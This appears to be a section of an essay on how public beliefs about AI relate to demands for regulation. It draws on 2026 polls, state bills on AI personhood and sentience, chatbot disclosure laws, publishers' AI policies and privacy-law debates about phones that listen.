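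## What beliefs do to demands for regulation

Most people who worry about AI use it anyway, but many of them want the government to restrict it. In the summer of 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 68% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much. Even among heavy users, 63% said it had done too little. Folk theories could explain some of this demand. A person who thinks her phone eavesdrops, or that a chatbot has a will of its own, has an obvious reason to want new laws, but so does a truck driver who expects AI to take his job.

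### What Americans ask for

AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, polled 2,140 American adults in September 2026 (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

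People can want AI to slow down without misunderstanding it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) notes that leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were also calling for a slowdown, so that regulation could catch up. President Trump opposed a slowdown because he was concerned China would gain an advantage.

In another September poll, described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), slowing AI down was also much more popular than stopping it. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

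The wording of a question affects how much regulation people seem to want. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. Annenberg found a higher share, 68%, who thought the government had done too little, but some of them may still not want strict rules.

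In its AIMS survey of November 2026, the Sentience Institute found that 69% of Americans supported a ban on creating sentient AI and 85% wanted AI to be subservient to humans. Since 2021, support for welfare standards to protect sentient AIs had fallen from 59% to 51%, and the share who thought sentient AIs deserved respect had fallen from 75% to 64%.

Many people must hold views that seem to conflict but are compatible. At least 20% support both the ban and the welfare standards (69 + 51 − 100), and at least 49% want AI to be subservient but also think a sentient AI would deserve respect. Someone may oppose creating beings that can suffer and still want to protect any that exist. Supporters of the ban may also have opposite motives, fearing either that a sentient AI would harm people or that people would harm it. Enforcing the ban would require a test for sentience, but in the survey by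 Dreksler and colleagues, neither the public nor AI researchers were confident that anyone would be able to tell whether an AI is sentient.

### Whether folk theories cause these demands

The belief that sentient AI already exists can't explain most of the support for a ban. Only 17% of Americans held this belief in 2026, so even if all of them supported the ban, they would make up only a quarter of its supporters. The belief also can't explain why support for welfare standards fell, because about as many people held it in 2021. Ratings of AI's feelings can't explain the fall either, because they were back at their 2021 level.

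Janet Pauketat, who led the survey, links the fall to growing worry about harm from AI. She thinks people are reacting against sentient AIs "as if they were already here". Alternatively, the words "sentient AI" may have made people think of a film character in 2021 and of a company's chatbot in 2026. The national totals fit both explanations.

AIMS respondents answer questions about both sentience and bans, and the Sentience Institute shares its data, so researchers could check whether people who see a mind in AI are more supportive of bans. The institute's 2026 announcement gives only totals. The closest result is from its 2023 survey on AI safety, in which people who saw AI as a threat tended to attribute less mind to language models. If people feared AI mainly because they thought it had a mind, those who saw it as a threat should attribute more mind to it.

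Even a strong link between a belief and a demand would not show that one caused the other. Suppose 600 out of 1,000 people distrust technology companies and 400 trust them. Distrust makes people more likely to believe that phones listen and, separately, more likely to want a strict privacy law:

| | Believe phones listen | Want the law, among believers | Don't believe it | Want the law, among the rest |
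|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 who distrust companies | 480 | 384 (80%) | 120 | 96 (80%) |
| 400 who trust them | 120 | 48 (40%) | 280 | 112 (40%) |
| All 1,000 | 600 | 432 (72%) | 400 | 208 (52%) |

In the bottom row, people who believe that phones listen are 20 percentage points more likely to want the law. But among people with the same view of companies, believers and nonbelievers are equally likely to want it. A pollster who asked only about phones and laws would probably conclude that the belief caused the demand.

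Real distrust is common enough to have this effect. In a May poll (CBS News, 2026), 78% of Americans said that AI companies and developers were trying to replace human workers with AI, and 78% said they were trying to give themselves more power. Many of the same people were also among the 71% who thought the companies were trying to advance science and medicine.

Worry about jobs is another likely cause. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% a year earlier. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, said his main concern was losing work to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *Terminator*, the film in which "the robots came back and killed everybody". If he told a pollster that AI was developing too fast, the pollster could not tell from that answer whether he was thinking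 of self-driving trucks or *Terminator*.

Politics also seems to matter more than experience with AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little, a gap of 22 points, compared with only eight between people who never used AI and heavy users. Attitudes have also changed quickly within the parties. In late 2024, according to Rutgers, 56% of Democrats had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans. By September 2026, Democrats were the more worried party, with 76% telling AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. The two questions differ, but Democrats are unlikely to have changed their theory of how AI works that much in two years while Republicans kept theirs. A simpler explanation is that many people's view of AI depends partly on who is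 president and what he says about it.

In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, articles about AI's dangers changed more opinions than wording that described AI in human terms, which also suggests that folk theories have a limited effect. But the experiment doesn't show what laws readers would support.

### Laws on whether AI is a person

Some state legislators want to settle by law whether AI is a person, and a few also want to settle whether it is sentient. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts such bills in twelve states since 2022. Several of them are described in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban* (Fox News), *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* (SAN) and *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (AI Law Wiki, 2026).

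| State | What the law or bill would do | Status | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Reserve legal rights and personhood for human beings | Law since 2022 | Fox News, The Regulatory Review |
| North Dakota | Stop government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person | Law since 2023 | SAN, The Regulatory Review |
| Utah | The same | Law since 2024 | SAN, The Regulatory Review |
| Tennessee | Exclude AI from the legal meaning of "human being", "life" and "natural person" | Awaiting the governor's signature in late April 2026 | AI Law Wiki |
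| Oklahoma | Deny AI personhood | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026 | SAN, The Regulatory Review |
| Missouri | Declare AI non-sentient and bar it from marriage, property and corporate roles | Pending in June 2026 | Fox News, The Regulatory Review |

*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts four bills as passed, those in Idaho, North Dakota, Tennessee and Utah, but The Regulatory Review still listed Tennessee's as pending at the end of June. Oklahoma's bill does not appear to have become law. Eger (2026), in *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump’s order*, reports that most of the state's attempts to regulate AI stalled in that session.

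A law can deny that AI is a legal person without relying on a theory of its mind, because legal personhood doesn't depend on having feelings. A company can own property and go to court as a legal person, although nobody thinks it has feelings, and a dog's feelings don't entitle it to own a house. Idaho's law, as Fox News describes it, therefore takes no position on whether a chatbot is sentient.

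The main clause of Ohio's House Bill 469 states that "AI systems are declared to be nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law, according to *Ohio House Bill 469*, a post on the website LessWrong. Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, explains that an AI system also could not marry, own property, lead a business or bear liability, and that developers would have to prioritise safety in its design.

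The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI to include any software or machine "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", so it would also apply to systems that nobody has built yet. A legislator who is sure that ChatGPT feels nothing might still hesitate to vote for the bill, since most of the AI researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues thought that AI with subjective experience would probably exist by 2100. The bill would please many of the 85% of the public who want AI to be subservient, but the welfare standards that 51% support would not protect any AI if none can be sentient in law.

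*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* argues that lawmakers would be especially unwise to declare that AI can't be conscious, because they can't resolve a scientific and philosophical question. It treats personhood as a harder case, with possible benefits as well as drawbacks. The article in *The Regulatory Review* objects that such laws close the question permanently, which is too strong, because a later legislature could repeal them, though it might be slow to do so.

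The Ohio bill will probably fail anyway. In November 2026, Trau reported that the state still had no substantial AI regulation and was unlikely to pass any before lawmakers' December deadline (*Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*).

Other people's folk theories seem to have influenced Cody Maynard, the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill. He told a reporter that people were trying to marry AI companions and asking whether the systems were sentient, according to SAN. He said AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would". That comparison is itself a folk theory, and comparisons with a tool were among the most common that Cheng and colleagues collected.

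Other legislators care more about who is liable for harm. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) describes a September 2026 proposal to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability. Such a rule could be useful whatever AI turns out to be. Some people interviewed by Shi and colleagues blamed the model itself for a manipulative reply, and a company might want a court to do the same.

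*Legal Personhood of Potential People*, in the California Law Review, points out that the states that have denied personhood to AI have also adopted laws declaring that embryos are people. Legislators there were arguing about who counts as a person before chatbots came along, so their votes on AI may show little about how they think a chatbot works.

### Rules on what chatbots must disclose

Bills about how chatbots present themselves are far more common than bills about personhood. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Some would require regular disclosures to users, and some would regulate chatbots that seem human or emotional. Michigan's SB 760, for example, which had passed one chamber, covers humanlike systems but doesn't require regular disclosures.

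Nebraska's governor signed a law in April 2026 that includes disclosure requirements and safety protocols for chatbots open to the public, according to AI Law Wiki. The legislature approved it 49 to 0, and it takes effect in July 2027. Tennessee's governor signed a narrower law that prohibits AI from presenting itself as a mental health professional, the kind of deception in Shi and colleagues' scenario of the fake licensed counsellor.

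Disclosure rules are also popular. In the August 2026 survey that Rutgers describes, fewer than 6% of Americans opposed any of the rules they were asked about, such as requiring schools to disclose when AI evaluates students.

A notice that a chatbot is not human corrects only the belief that a person is typing the replies. It would do little to change whether users think the machine has feelings, since the people who told Colombatto and Fleming that ChatGPT might be conscious already knew it was a machine. It also wouldn't help people who think every answer comes from a database, who would learn more from a notice that the chatbot had answered without searching. A general warning about errors may protect the company more than the user, since such warnings made it harder for some of Shi and colleagues' participants to assign blame.

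### Folk theories in publishers' rules

Publishers and professional associations, like legislators, write theories of AI into their rules. Lin examined the AI policies of the academic publisher SAGE, the Association for Psychological Science (APS) and the American Psychological Association (APA), as they stood on 1 April 2026. He found signs of five of the six misconceptions he describes, all except the idea that safety training is a removable filter.

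| What the policy tells authors | Misconception Lin sees in it | What it could lead an editor to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| A model can write text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible" (APS) | It is just autocomplete | The product may also use search and checking tools |
| Some models know only what was published before a certain date (SAGE, APS) | It gives the average of the internet | The product may look up newer work |
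| A model may reproduce substantial text from other sources (SAGE, APS) | It only repeats its training data | Uncredited paraphrase, or an argument copied in new words |
| The organisation that runs the AI will likely have access to what people enter (APA) | It remembers everything | Storage and access depend on the product and its settings |
| AI can't replicate "human creative and critical thinking" (SAGE, APS) | It understands nothing | How well the model does the particular task |

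The third row shows how a partial theory can weaken a rule. An editor who expects copied text might accept a paper because plagiarism software finds no matching passages, even though a model took the whole argument from someone else's article. Lin wants editors to also ask whether a paper borrows ideas or structure without credit. For factual claims, he wants authors to explain which tools they used and how they checked the results against primary sources.

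Some of Lin's criticisms are harsher than the wording deserves. The APA's sentence includes the word "likely" and is good advice for a reviewer about to paste a confidential manuscript into a chatbot. Many models have a training cutoff, and SAGE and APS attribute the problem only to "some" of them. The claim about creative and critical thinking has no such qualification, and Lin's objection to it is stronger. He chose these passages to illustrate the misconceptions he describes and did not measure how common they are or whether they led to bad editorial decisions.

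### Whether a false belief helps or harms privacy law

The eavesdropping belief raises a similar problem for privacy campaigns. Willison argues that people who care enough to press legislators for change need to understand "exactly what's going on". He is especially concerned when technically minded people hold this belief, because others rely on them for explanations.

Willison rejects the common reply that believing phones listen to us does no harm if it alerts people to the other creepy things companies do. A stronger version of that reply is that someone who complains that advertisers know too much about her private life may be right even if her phone never listened, just as people with the wrong theory of thermostats were right to turn the dial down at night.

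The harm depends largely on what kind of law people ask for:

| Possible law | What it would do to ads that match conversations |
|---|---|
| Ban recording conversations for advertising | Nothing, if the matches come from tracking or chance |
| Require consent before data brokers sell personal data | Probably make such ads rarer, if many people refused |
| Ban targeting ads with personal data, however companies collect it | Leave only the matches that arise by chance |

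A person can support the last law for the wrong reason and still get what she wants, because the law applies whether the data came from a microphone or a cookie. In the earlier example of Ana, the ban would remove most of the matches.

A campaign for the first law could succeed without changing the ads people see. The law might also add little, since the FTC took the position in the "Active Listening" case that collecting voice data without adequate consent would already be illegal.

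Surveys only partly support Willison's fear that the microphone theory draws attention away from real tracking. Many of the Americans Segijn and colleagues surveyed seem to blame both. Privacy also gets plenty of attention. Of the 13 areas the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about, privacy had the worst balance of opinion, with only 6% expecting AI to be good for it.

Willison's concern that people will conclude nothing can be fixed has more support. Charlotte, the focus-group participant who saw no way to stop her devices listening, might have been just as resigned if she had known about data brokers instead. But a law can require brokers to ask for consent or delete their files. A law against secret listening would do little to reassure her, because someone who thinks companies already listen in secret has no reason to expect them to stop.
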